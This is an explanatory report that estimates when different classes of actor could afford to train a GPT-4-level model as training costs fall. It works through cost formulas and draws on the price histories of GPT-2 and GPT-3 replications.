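# When States, Firms, Universities and Individuals Can Afford to Train a Past Frontier AI Model

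## How the year an actor can afford a training run is calculated

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and training one costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Matching that model a few years later costs far less, because better chips provide more computation per dollar and better training methods need less computation to reach the same ability. Smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals, can then afford to train a model that only a very large company could train when it was new. Given a starting cost and the rate at which it falls, we can calculate each actor's affordability date, which is the year the actor could pay to train a model as good as GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023.

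Image classification offers an unusually clean record of such a fall because the test and the pass mark stayed the same. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs on which researchers check whether a program can name what a picture shows. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* tracked the lowest price each year of training a system to 93% accuracy on it. That price fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.60 in 2021. The report puts the fall at 223-fold, although its two prices give about 242. Either way, the price fell by a factor of nearly four each year, halving about every six months.

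Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the same example and name two causes. One is hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. The other is better algorithms, which halved the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the hardware trend alone would cut the price by a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend by a factor of 40. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, which is close to the recorded fall but somewhat smaller. The comparison is rough because the AI Index took its prices from MLPerf, a contest whose entrants all train a common architecture and so cannot use every algorithmic advance.

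### What a training run costs

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pilz and colleagues model the conversion of money into performance in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ represents hardware price-performance. That compute yields a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance takes less money, which they call the access effect, and a given sum buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. An affordability date measures only the access effect. A university that can afford to train a GPT-4-level model in some year has not caught up with the frontier, because the same improvements also give the largest developers more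 performance for their money.

Most published prices refer to the final training run, the single run that produces the finished model. One standard way to estimate its cost comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by a research group that keeps records of AI models and their inputs:

cost of the final run = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation × lifetime)

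Price-performance here means a chip's peak operations per second per dollar of its purchase price. Utilisation is the share of that peak that real training achieves, which Epoch AI assumes is 35%. Lifetime is how long the owner keeps the chip before replacing it, which Epoch AI assumes is two years.

GPT-4 can serve as a test case. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats 10²⁶ FLOP as roughly five times GPT-4's training compute, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip of GPT-4's generation, performs about 310 trillion operations a second, and *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists its price as $19,000. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, each dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run costs about $56 million.

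Scharre's own figure is $50 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The three numbers are close, but they don't warrant much confidence, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute and all three rely on outside estimates. Cottier and colleagues consider their method accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use for training). Estimates based on the hourly prices cloud providers charge to rent chips are about twice as high on average.

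None of these sums would have covered the price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run, because the run used up only a small part of the hardware's useful life. If a run costs $100,000 under the formula, a group that spends $100,000 on chips can complete it, but only by using them for nothing else throughout their two-year life. To finish in a month or two, the group would have to rent a much larger cluster. The affordability date is therefore when an actor could pay for the computation, and a buyer with one machine might finish two years later.

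### The formula

Let C₀ be the cost of the final run at the starting date. Let A be the algorithmic halving time, the number of months it takes for better methods and data to halve the training compute needed. Let H be the number of months it takes for hardware price-performance to double, which halves the price of each operation.

After *t* months, the compute needed for the same ability has shrunk to 2^(−t/A) of what it was. The price per operation has shrunk to 2^(−t/H). Cost is the number of operations times the price of each, so the two factors multiply:

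C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/A) × 2^(−t/H)

Multiplying powers of two means adding their exponents, which leaves a single exponential:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/T), where T = 1 / (1/A + 1/H)

T is the combined halving time. It is always shorter than either A or H because the two rates of halving add up, just as two pumps together empty a tank sooner than the faster pump would alone.

To find the affordability date for an actor with a budget of B dollars, set C(t) equal to B and solve for *t*:

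t = T × log₂(C₀ / B)

The logarithm is the number of times the price must halve to equal the budget, and T is the time each halving takes. If the budget is at least C₀, the actor could have paid at the start.

This simple formula holds A and H constant throughout, whereas real algorithmic progress arrives in separate inventions. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) make this point in the conference version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* about image classifiers, where the gains came from particular ideas such as batch normalisation and residual connections. A smooth curve through such steps can match the overall progress over six years but still be off by many months at any given moment.

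The formula also gives every actor the same A, which assumes that knowledge spreads. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, lists the spread of knowledge, along with hardware and algorithms, as a reason the cost of reproducing a demonstrated ability falls. If the leading developers keep their methods secret, followers will face a longer halving time than the leaders do.

The usual value of A for language models comes from an Epoch AI study of 231 models, which put the time it takes for the compute needed to halve at about 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14). The study measured performance by how well models predict text. "GPT-4-level" usually means matching GPT-4's scores on the benchmarks of its day, and training after the main run can raise those scores in ways the estimate doesn't include. That would make the compute needed to match GPT-4 fall faster than the estimate.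 But Epoch AI also warns that the benefit of an innovation depends on the size of the model, so its results can't simply be applied to small compute budgets. The affordability dates for universities and individuals do apply them to small budgets, which is a good reason to trust those dates less than the date for firms.

### Budgets for four classes of actor

The formula requires a value of B for each class of actor. No official statistic provides these values, so this report assumes $10,000 for an individual, $100,000 for a university group, $3 million for a mid-size firm, and $50 million or more for a state. The values are in 2022 dollars and stay fixed over time. Pilz and colleagues also hold each actor's spending constant, but they use only three groups and put individuals and academic researchers together.

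The university figure has the best evidence. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the general range was one to eight. Of the respondents, 85% had no money for cloud computing and relied on machines that their institution owned. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, along with a survey of 229 first authors. The median paper also used four GPUs, though the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, but the survey answers pointed to the same one-to-eight range.

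In Khandelwal and colleagues' price list, a server with four A100 GPUs costs about $85,000 and one with four of the newer H100s about $130,000, so $100,000 is about the price of the machine that a typical academic project already uses. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compared computing research spending at 146 research-intensive American universities in the 2024 fiscal year. The median university spent $14.9 million in most states and $6.1 million in the states that qualify for a federal programme supporting less-funded research systems. A $100,000 run would be a large expense for one project but less than 2% of even the smaller figure. Individual researchers may not be able to get that share of their university's spending, however, and in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or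 lower.

There is little evidence to support the $10,000 budget for an individual. It represents a committed enthusiast who buys a strong home machine or rents computing power of the same value. Two consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer cost about $4,000 in the same price list, and two workstation cards in a similar machine would cost about $11,000. Many people spend $10,000 on a hobby, though most do not.

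The $3 million figure for a mid-size firm is based on the costs of particular projects. Cottier and colleagues report that BLOOM, an open language model that an international research collaboration trained on a public grant, cost about $3 million, including experiments. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million (793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour). Neither developer was a mid-size firm, but these amounts show what a serious attempt at a large language model costs when the developer is not aiming for the frontier. A company with a few hundred employees could raise that much for a project it cared about. Scharre reports that the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion cost only $600,000 to train.

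States spend far more. Allen and Taufer report that in the United States, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 just to set up the operations centre of a national AI research resource, and the Department of Energy opened a $293 million funding call for AI in science in March. Small rich countries can spend similar amounts. A Swiss researcher in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a national initiative with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $300 million. Fifty million dollars is therefore a low estimate of what a government can spend once it has decided to invest in AI. It would still be a lot of money for many poorer governments, so the calculation for states does not apply to all of them.

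### Dates for a GPT-4-level model

The baseline inputs come from Scharre's projection: C₀ = $50 million in 2022, A = 8.4 months, and H = 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. The combined halving time is

T = 1 / (1/8.4 + 1/25.2) = 6.3 months

The cost halves every 6.3 months, or 12 / 6.3 = 1.9 times a year, so it falls by a factor of 2^1.9, or about 3.7, every year. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.7 and better hardware a factor of 1.4.

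Take the university group. Its budget is a 500th of the starting price. The price must halve log₂(500) = 8.97 times, and at 6.3 months each this takes 56.5 months, or about four years and eight months. Counting from January 2022, the date falls in September 2026. The same steps give the others:

| Actor | Budget | Starting price ÷ budget | Halvings needed | Months | Affordability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
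| State | $50 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | January 2022 |
| Mid-size firm | $3 million | 17 | 4.1 | 26 | February 2024 |
| University group | $100,000 | 500 | 9.0 | 56 | September 2026 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 5,000 | 12.3 | 77 | June 2028 |

The months in the last column are more precise than the inputs allow. Scharre dates the $50 million only to 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August of that year. Counting from August instead of January makes every date seven months later, which puts university groups in the spring of 2027 and individuals at the beginning of 2029. The calculation supports dates no more exact than "about 2024", "late 2026" and "about 2028".

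Errors in the budgets have little effect on the dates. Doubling a budget brings the date forward by one halving time, 6.3 months, and multiplying it by ten brings it forward by 21 months. A reader who thinks a university group could find $200,000 can move its date half a year earlier, and one who thinks an individual would stop at $5,000 can move that date half a year later. The starting price also has a small effect. Using Cottier and colleagues' $40 million instead of $50 million brings every date after the first forward by two months.

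### When the whole project has to fit the budget

A developer pays for experiments, failed runs, data and staff as well as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate from the records of several large models that a project's total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, compared with $40 million for the hardware and electricity used in the final run. Salaries and equity for research staff made up 29% to 49% of total cost in the four projects they studied in detail.

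The record suggests that followers avoid only some of this extra cost, even though they know that the model can be built and often roughly how. OPT-175B was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, and its developers put the total cost at about twice that of the largest run. In the BLOOM project, the final run used 37% of the energy, so the project's total computing was about 2.7 times that of the final run.

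If all computation costs 2.2 times as much as the final run and staff account for 29% to 49% of the project's total cost, the project costs between 3.1 and 4.3 times as much as the run. Scharre's rounder figures of $50 million for the run and around $100 million for the whole project give a factor of two. Three is a reasonable middle value. Tripling the price delays the dates by only 10 months, because it adds log₂(3) = 1.58 halvings. The date becomes December 2024 for mid-size firms, July 2027 for university groups, and April 2029 for individuals. A state with exactly $50 million would have had to wait until October 2022.

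The calculation assumes that all of a project's costs fall as fast as the cost of computation, but salaries do not. A university group that has to spend half of its $100,000 budget on an engineer has $50,000 left for computing and must wait another 6.3 months to afford the run. If the engineer costs $100,000, the group can never afford it, however cheap the chips become. For individuals and academics, the calculation assumes that someone works unpaid or is paid from another budget, which is often true of doctoral students and hobbyists but rarely true of firms.

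The cost of a run also depends on the group's skill. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of several models with default settings and with the best combination of known efficiency methods. That combination made training 4.3 times faster on average for Pythia models. A group that did not know those methods would pay 4.3 times as much for the same run and would be able to afford it 13 months later than a group that did.

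In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher", and may need far less data and computation as a result. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls it a loophole when accounting rules let such a developer leave out the teacher's training, and finds that loophole in the recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The objection is sound for regulators who want to know how much computation went into a model, but an estimate of affordability should leave out the teacher's training because the follower does not pay for it. This lower cost is available only while a stronger model exists and its owner lets others use its outputs.

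### When the rate is wrong

The effect of an error in the yearly rate grows with each year of the projection. If costs fall threefold a year instead of 3.7-fold, the true price is only about 25% above the projected one after one year, but nearly four times the projected one after six. The date for individuals then moves from June 2028 to the autumn of 2029. For a mid-size firm, which needs the price to halve only about four times, the delay is five months.

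Scharre gives 95% confidence intervals of 5.3 to 13 months for the algorithmic halving time and 1.6 to 2.91 years for the doubling time of hardware price-performance. Costs fall 7.4-fold a year if both inputs are at the fast end of their intervals, and 2.4-fold if both are at the slow end.

| Actor | Both trends fast | Baseline | Both trends slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size firm | May 2023 | February 2024 | March 2025 |
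| University group | February 2025 | September 2026 | January 2029 |
| Individual | April 2026 | June 2028 | September 2031 |

The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the outer columns overstate the spread that these intervals imply. But the intervals cover only uncertainty about past trends, not the possibility that the pace will change, and other estimates of the algorithmic rate lie well outside them. The gap between the fast and slow cases is under two years for firms and more than five for individuals.

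Algorithmic progress affects the result far more than hardware progress does. If hardware had stopped improving in 2022, algorithmic progress alone would still bring the price down to an individual's $10,000 budget by August 2030, about two years later than the baseline. With hardware progress alone, the price would not reach $10,000 until 2047.

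## GPT-2: from a company's budget to an individual's, 2019 to 2026

The cost of training GPT-2 has already fallen from what a company could afford to what an individual can, so its price history offers a test of the formula. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was one of the most capable language models of its time. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, puts the cost of the final run at about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, but he took these figures from a Reddit thread and a model card, not from the company's accounts.

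Under the budgets assumed above, a university group with $100,000 could have paid for that run in 2019, but an individual with $10,000 could not. Tripling the price to cover a whole project gives about $130,000, which is slightly over the university group's budget.

By July 2024, Karpathy had written llm.c, a training program in C and CUDA. It retrained the full-size GPT-2 in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips, for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). If the price fell steadily between 2019 and 2024, it dropped below an individual's budget of $10,000 around the start of 2021.

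In October 2025, Karpathy released nanochat, roughly 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from start to finish. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that an eight-H100 machine rented for about $24 an hour and took 12 hours to train a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2, at a cost of $288. On 29 January 2026, the machine needed 3.04 hours, which cost $73.

The training time kept falling for several weeks. The introduction to nanochat gives two hours and $48, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a teaching text, still gave that price in October. The fastest run listed by Apidog, a software company, took 1.65 hours and cost about $40. Renters who let the provider take the machine back at any moment can pay closer to $15 for the two-hour run.

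| Date | Training code | Machine | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's own | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 12 | $24 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $24 | $40 |

### What counts as matching GPT-2

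For nanochat, Karpathy compares models on CORE, an average over 22 sets of test questions, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the January model scored 0.2585. In 2024 Karpathy relied on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and warned that the evaluations were not comprehensive. The $672 and $73 models were therefore compared with GPT-2 on different tests, so the size of the drop in cost is less certain.

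The January model's margin over GPT-2 is also smaller than the noise in the scores. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* records seven identical runs of a later version, in which CORE ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677 and three of the seven models scored below GPT-2. Someone who rents a machine for a single run could therefore pay for a model that falls slightly short of GPT-2. The next record made that much less likely, with five runs of 1.80 hours averaging 0.2690.

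Two models with equal CORE scores can still have different strengths. The January model was trained on web pages selected for educational content, which probably helps more with exam-style questions than with fiction or conversation.

### What individuals can train

Individuals can now train models well beyond GPT-2. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes writing a model in the evenings and training it in 43 hours on eight rented B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. The model's CORE score of 0.384 is far above GPT-2's, and the run cost a tenth of the budget assumed for an individual.

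These results depend on renting data-centre chips. The model page *nanochat d24 base champion* documents an attempt on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory that reached only about 59% of GPT-2's score. Even $48 can be too much for a whole class. *Agentic Large Language Models* has its students train a model with 4 layers, instead of the roughly 24 needed to match GPT-2, because courses have little money for GPUs.

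### What changed in the code and data

GPT-2 and nanochat are both transformers, the standard design for language models, but nanochat adds many later improvements. One is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters) that spreads each change more evenly across directions. Most of nanochat's layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, which reduces the arithmetic. A routine called Flash Attention 3 uses the H100 more efficiently when the model relates tokens to one another. The January run used training text from FineWeb-edu, a free collection of educational web pages from the company Hugging Face.

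The largest single gain after January came from switching to Nvidia's free ClimbMix dataset in early March, which cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Another contributor found the dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic had saved 4%, and doubling the amount of text the model processes between updates had saved 5%. AI agents that Karpathy left to run experiments on a 12-layer model found changes that also worked on the 24-layer model, saving another 11%.

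Many of nanochat's methods originated in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants start from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Most of the gain came early. The record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and then barely moved until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

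Retraining the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 cost $20 in May 2024, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). Retraining the full-size model cost $672 two months later, so the small model's price is a poor guide to the full model's.

### How fast the price fell

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy describes the fall in the cost of training GPT-2 from $43,000 to $73 as 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The baseline for GPT-4 assumes that the cost falls 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, training GPT-2 would have cost $73 by the end of 2023, two years before it did. If the cost of training GPT-4 falls as slowly as GPT-2's did, a mid-size firm could afford the run in early 2025, a university group in late 2028 and an individual in 2031. Those dates are close to the ones in the previous section's slow case.

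The recent pace is faster. The price fell from $672 to $73 in about 18 months, which is 9.2-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. Because both runs used eight H100s, the fall is easy to split:

- Running time fell from 24 hours to 3.04, a factor of 7.9.
- The hourly price of the machine fell from $28 to $24, a factor of 1.17.

Multiplying the two gives 9.2, so better code, methods and data account for nearly all of the fall, apart from whatever the change of test contributed.

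The price fell 2.3-fold in the 15 months to October 2025, then fourfold in the next three and a half months, on the same type of machine at the same rent. The fall sped up that winter because Karpathy was working on the problem. Any yearly rate taken from this record therefore depends partly on when skilled people chose to work on an old model, and they may have had little reason to do so in the early 2020s.

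The same split for 2019 to 2026 is much less certain. The hourly price fell by a factor of 11, from $256 to $24, and the running time fell by a factor of 55. But the H100 is a faster chip than the TPU v3, so the shorter running time reflects better hardware as well as better methods.

We can separate the two by counting operations. The January run of nanochat took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. We estimate the 2019 figure from the chips. A TPU v3 performs up to 123 trillion operations a second, so at the 35% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, 32 of them would have performed about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 168 hours, 19 times as many as nanochat needed.

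However, Google's list price of $8 an hour in 2019 was for a board of four chips. If OpenAI used 32 boards, the $43,000 is right and the run took about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, 77 times nanochat's total. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, the run cost about $11,000, and the cost of training GPT-2 has since fallen about 150-fold, or by about half each year.

| What "32 TPU v3" means | Cost in 2019 | Total fall | Fall in operations needed | Fall in price per operation |
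|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 boards (128 chips) | $43,000 | 590-fold | 77-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 32 chips | $11,000 | 150-fold | 19-fold | 7.7-fold |

In both cases the price per operation halved about every 28 months, close to the baseline's 25. The number of operations needed halved every 13 months in the first case and every 20 in the second, slower than the baseline's 8.4. If OpenAI's chips achieved only 20% of their peak, a lower utilisation than assumed here, the operations needed would have fallen 44-fold in the first case and 11-fold in the second, and the price per operation about 13-fold.

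### How far the case carries over to GPT-4

GPT-4's training took about 460,000 times as much computation as the January run of nanochat. One eight-H100 machine working at the same pace would need 160 years and $34 million in rent to repeat it. At that rent, better methods and data would have to cut the computation 340-fold to fit a university group's $100,000 budget and 3,400-fold to fit an individual's $10,000. Seven years of progress cut GPT-2's computation very roughly 19-fold to 77-fold. Cheaper chips would reduce the cut needed for GPT-4, but GPT-2's record gives little support to the earliest dates for individuals.

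A nanochat run also fits on one machine, whereas OpenAI had to keep thousands of chips working together to train GPT-4. This difference would shrink as the price of training fell. An individual with $10,000 can rent an eight-H100 machine for about 17 days, so one machine could finish any run within that budget, provided the model fits in its memory.

Data may be a more lasting obstacle. Hugging Face and Nvidia had already collected and filtered nanochat's training text and released it for free. A GPT-4-level model needs far more text, plus examples of good answers for later training. A small group could not prepare all of that on a $100,000 budget, so when it can afford to train such a model depends on other organisations continuing to publish this kind of data.

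The $73 also leaves out years of unpaid work on the methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much even a small improvement can cost. AI agents worked for two weeks on a version of the modded-nanogpt contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. At nanochat's assumed H100 price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $42,000, almost the same as the original GPT-2 run. An affordability date can leave out such costs as long as someone else pays them and publishes the results.

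Finding improvements is also much cheaper for a small model. At the GPU rental price used for nanochat, a record-speed run in the modded-nanogpt contest costs less than a dollar, so contestants can try thousands of ideas. Nobody can do that with runs that cost millions of dollars, so researchers have to test ideas on small models first. Karpathy thinks swarms of AI agents can improve any measure that takes few resources to evaluate, or that has a substitute that does, such as the performance of a smaller network (Fortune, 2026).

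Muon is evidence for that view. It came out of the modded-nanogpt contest, and *Aster* (2026) notes that it was later used to train Kimi K2, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Some improvements did not carry over even from modded-nanogpt to nanochat, whose model is only about ten times as large.

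## GPT-3: who could retrain it by 2022, and how many were expected to by 2024

GPT-3 is harder to retrain than GPT-2 because no single machine could do it in a reasonable time. OpenAI published the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020, and training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The rented machine that matched GPT-2 in three hours in January 2026 would need about two and a half years to do that much computation. Retraining GPT-3 therefore required a large cluster and people who could keep it running.

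*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022, was an early attempt to link the cost of training a model like GPT-3 to the kinds of actor that could pay it. (Cottier later led the 2024 study of frontier training costs.) Cottier made case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and surveyed the models published up to September 2022 for any that were "GPT-3-like". Thirteen models qualified, meaning that they predicted text, used all of their parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train.

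### What GPT-3 and its first copy cost

Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. The run for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of the model released in May 2022, cost an estimated $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), about a seventh as much. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimated computing costs were $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with 25 for GPT-3.

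Most of that fall came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used the A100, which rented for a similar price in 2022 but could be up to six times as efficient. Better methods contributed little because Meta was copying an old design, but free software made the work easier. Meta built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many chips.

Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's training cost is doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated the cost at $2 million, and *AI Trends in Depth* reports that the 2024 AI Index put it at $4.3 million. Both figures are below Cottier's 90% interval. They roughly agree with each other, because the AI Index used cloud rental prices, which are about twice an owner's costs. If they are right, GPT-3 cost between slightly more and two and a half times as much as OPT-175B, and most of the apparent sevenfold fall comes from overestimating GPT-3's cost.

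### The same quality for a third of the computation

In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, published a formula along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, which with the constant gives a total of about 2.00. Most of GPT-3's avoidable error came from having too little text, so OpenAI could have reduced the error with the same amount of computation by training a smaller model on more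 text.

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer can trade parameters for text while keeping compute fixed. Cottier lowered the compute until the best loss the formula allowed was equal to GPT-3's. The resulting model has about 15 billion parameters and is trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Its parameter and data terms are 0.14 and 0.17, which again bring the total loss to about 2.00, but training takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

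Cottier priced that run at $0.29 million for a developer with its own hardware ($0.12 million to $0.78 million) and at $0.96 million for one renting at list price ($0.38 million to $2.6 million). The gap comes from assuming that owners pay 30% of the rental price. Both figures fit the $3 million budget assumed here for a mid-size firm, even when tripled to $0.9 million and $2.9 million to cover a whole project. A university group with $100,000 was well short of both.

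Equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on any particular task, but there was some evidence that training a smaller model on more text worked in practice. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier and much larger DeepMind model, and clearly outperformed it. AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model from Amazon, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. This approach does need almost four times as much text as GPT-3 had, which is a real burden for a group that has to collect the text itself.

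### MosaicML's offer

In September 2022, Venigalla and Li announced in *Mosaic LLMs* that a customer of their company, the start-up MosaicML, could train a model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000. The model would have 30 billion parameters, train on 610 billion tokens and need 65% less compute than GPT-3. Training would take about 40 days on the 256 A100 chips they used for their measurements, at 40% utilisation. In an online poll that week, around 80% of respondents had guessed that it would cost more than $500,000.

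However, MosaicML's $450,000 quotation was for a model that nobody had finished training. Venigalla and Li had measured the speed of the run and used DeepMind's formula to predict the model's quality. Better evidence on quality came in June 2023, when MosaicML released a model of that size, MPT-30B, and said that it surpassed the original GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023). That supports the prediction about quality, but it doesn't show that a full training run cost $450,000.

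MosaicML trained a cheaper model, MPT-7B, in 9.5 days for $200,000, as Willison (2023) noted that May. Databricks, which now publishes MosaicML's work, compares its quality with that of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, so it has not been shown to match GPT-3. It was also no cheaper per operation. Training seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have cost about $170,000 at MosaicML's 2022 rate.

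The cost of training a model of GPT-3's quality fell 27-fold, or 4.1-fold a year, from Cottier's $12 million in May 2020 to $450,000 in September 2022. Starting from the AI Index's $4.3 million, it fell 9.6-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. This second comparison is fairer because both figures are prices for rented computing. The baseline rate of 3.7-fold a year used for GPT-4 lies between these two rates, so we can't tell from GPT-3 whether it is right.

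At the baseline rate, a cost of $450,000 in September 2022 would have fallen to about $5,500 by January 2026, within an individual's budget. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of that drop. At the price per operation that Karpathy paid for the January nanochat run, the 15-billion-parameter recipe would still cost about $180,000. The baseline holds only if better methods and data also cut the required computation 32-fold in a little over three years.

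### Who had done it

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years after GPT-3 came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state. No university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had trained one alone.

The companies varied widely in size. Naver, a South Korean internet firm, had assets of about $13 billion when it announced its model in May 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo that August, so a training run costing millions was a very large commitment.

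Universities and states took part by working with companies, each supplying what the other lacked. For BLOOM, French research agencies gave computing time worth about $3.4 million on a public supercomputer, and Hugging Face did much of the organising and engineering. Academics did the research for GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, and the start-up Zhipu AI paid for the 768 A100 chips. Cottier judged GLM-130B probably better than GPT-3. It scored about one percentage point higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and about nine points higher on a short version of BIG-bench, another test. Its developers chose which results to report, so the true margin may be smaller.

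The closest attempt by an independent group was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective founded to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI paid nothing for computing because the cloud company CoreWeave wanted someone to try out its new hardware. It finished the model in January 2022, using 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. The model was worse than GPT-3 but was one of the largest that anyone could freely download at the time. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the best free models in February 2022 as one to two orders of magnitude smaller than those in industry.

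Something besides money must also have held actors back, because Cottier guessed that thousands of companies and most states could have paid for the computation. Cottier estimated that Google, which had the means to match GPT-3 in 2020, took about 18 months to surpass it, while DeepMind, which was already building larger language models, took seven. Cottier attributed Google's delay to a lack of interest in scale. Actors may therefore train a model well after they can first afford to, or never.

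### Trading money for skill

A skilled team wastes less computation, so it can manage with a smaller budget. Cottier expressed this with a simple model of the total computing budget B:

B = Q × P × K × D / U

Q is the computation in the final run, and P is the list price of renting a chip per operation at full speed. K is the project's total computation divided by Q, so it grows with every experiment and failure. D is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and U is utilisation.

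For GPT-3's original design on A100 chips, Q × P comes to about $816,000. That would be the price of a single perfect run at list price. Dividing it by the budget gives the value of U / (K × D) that a team must reach, and Cottier worked out what this would mean in practice:

| Total computing budget | Required U / (K × D) | Utilisation (U) | Total compute ÷ final run (K) | Share of list price paid (D) |
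|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 50% | 2 | 30% |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 40% | 4 | 35% |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 30% | 5 | 63% |

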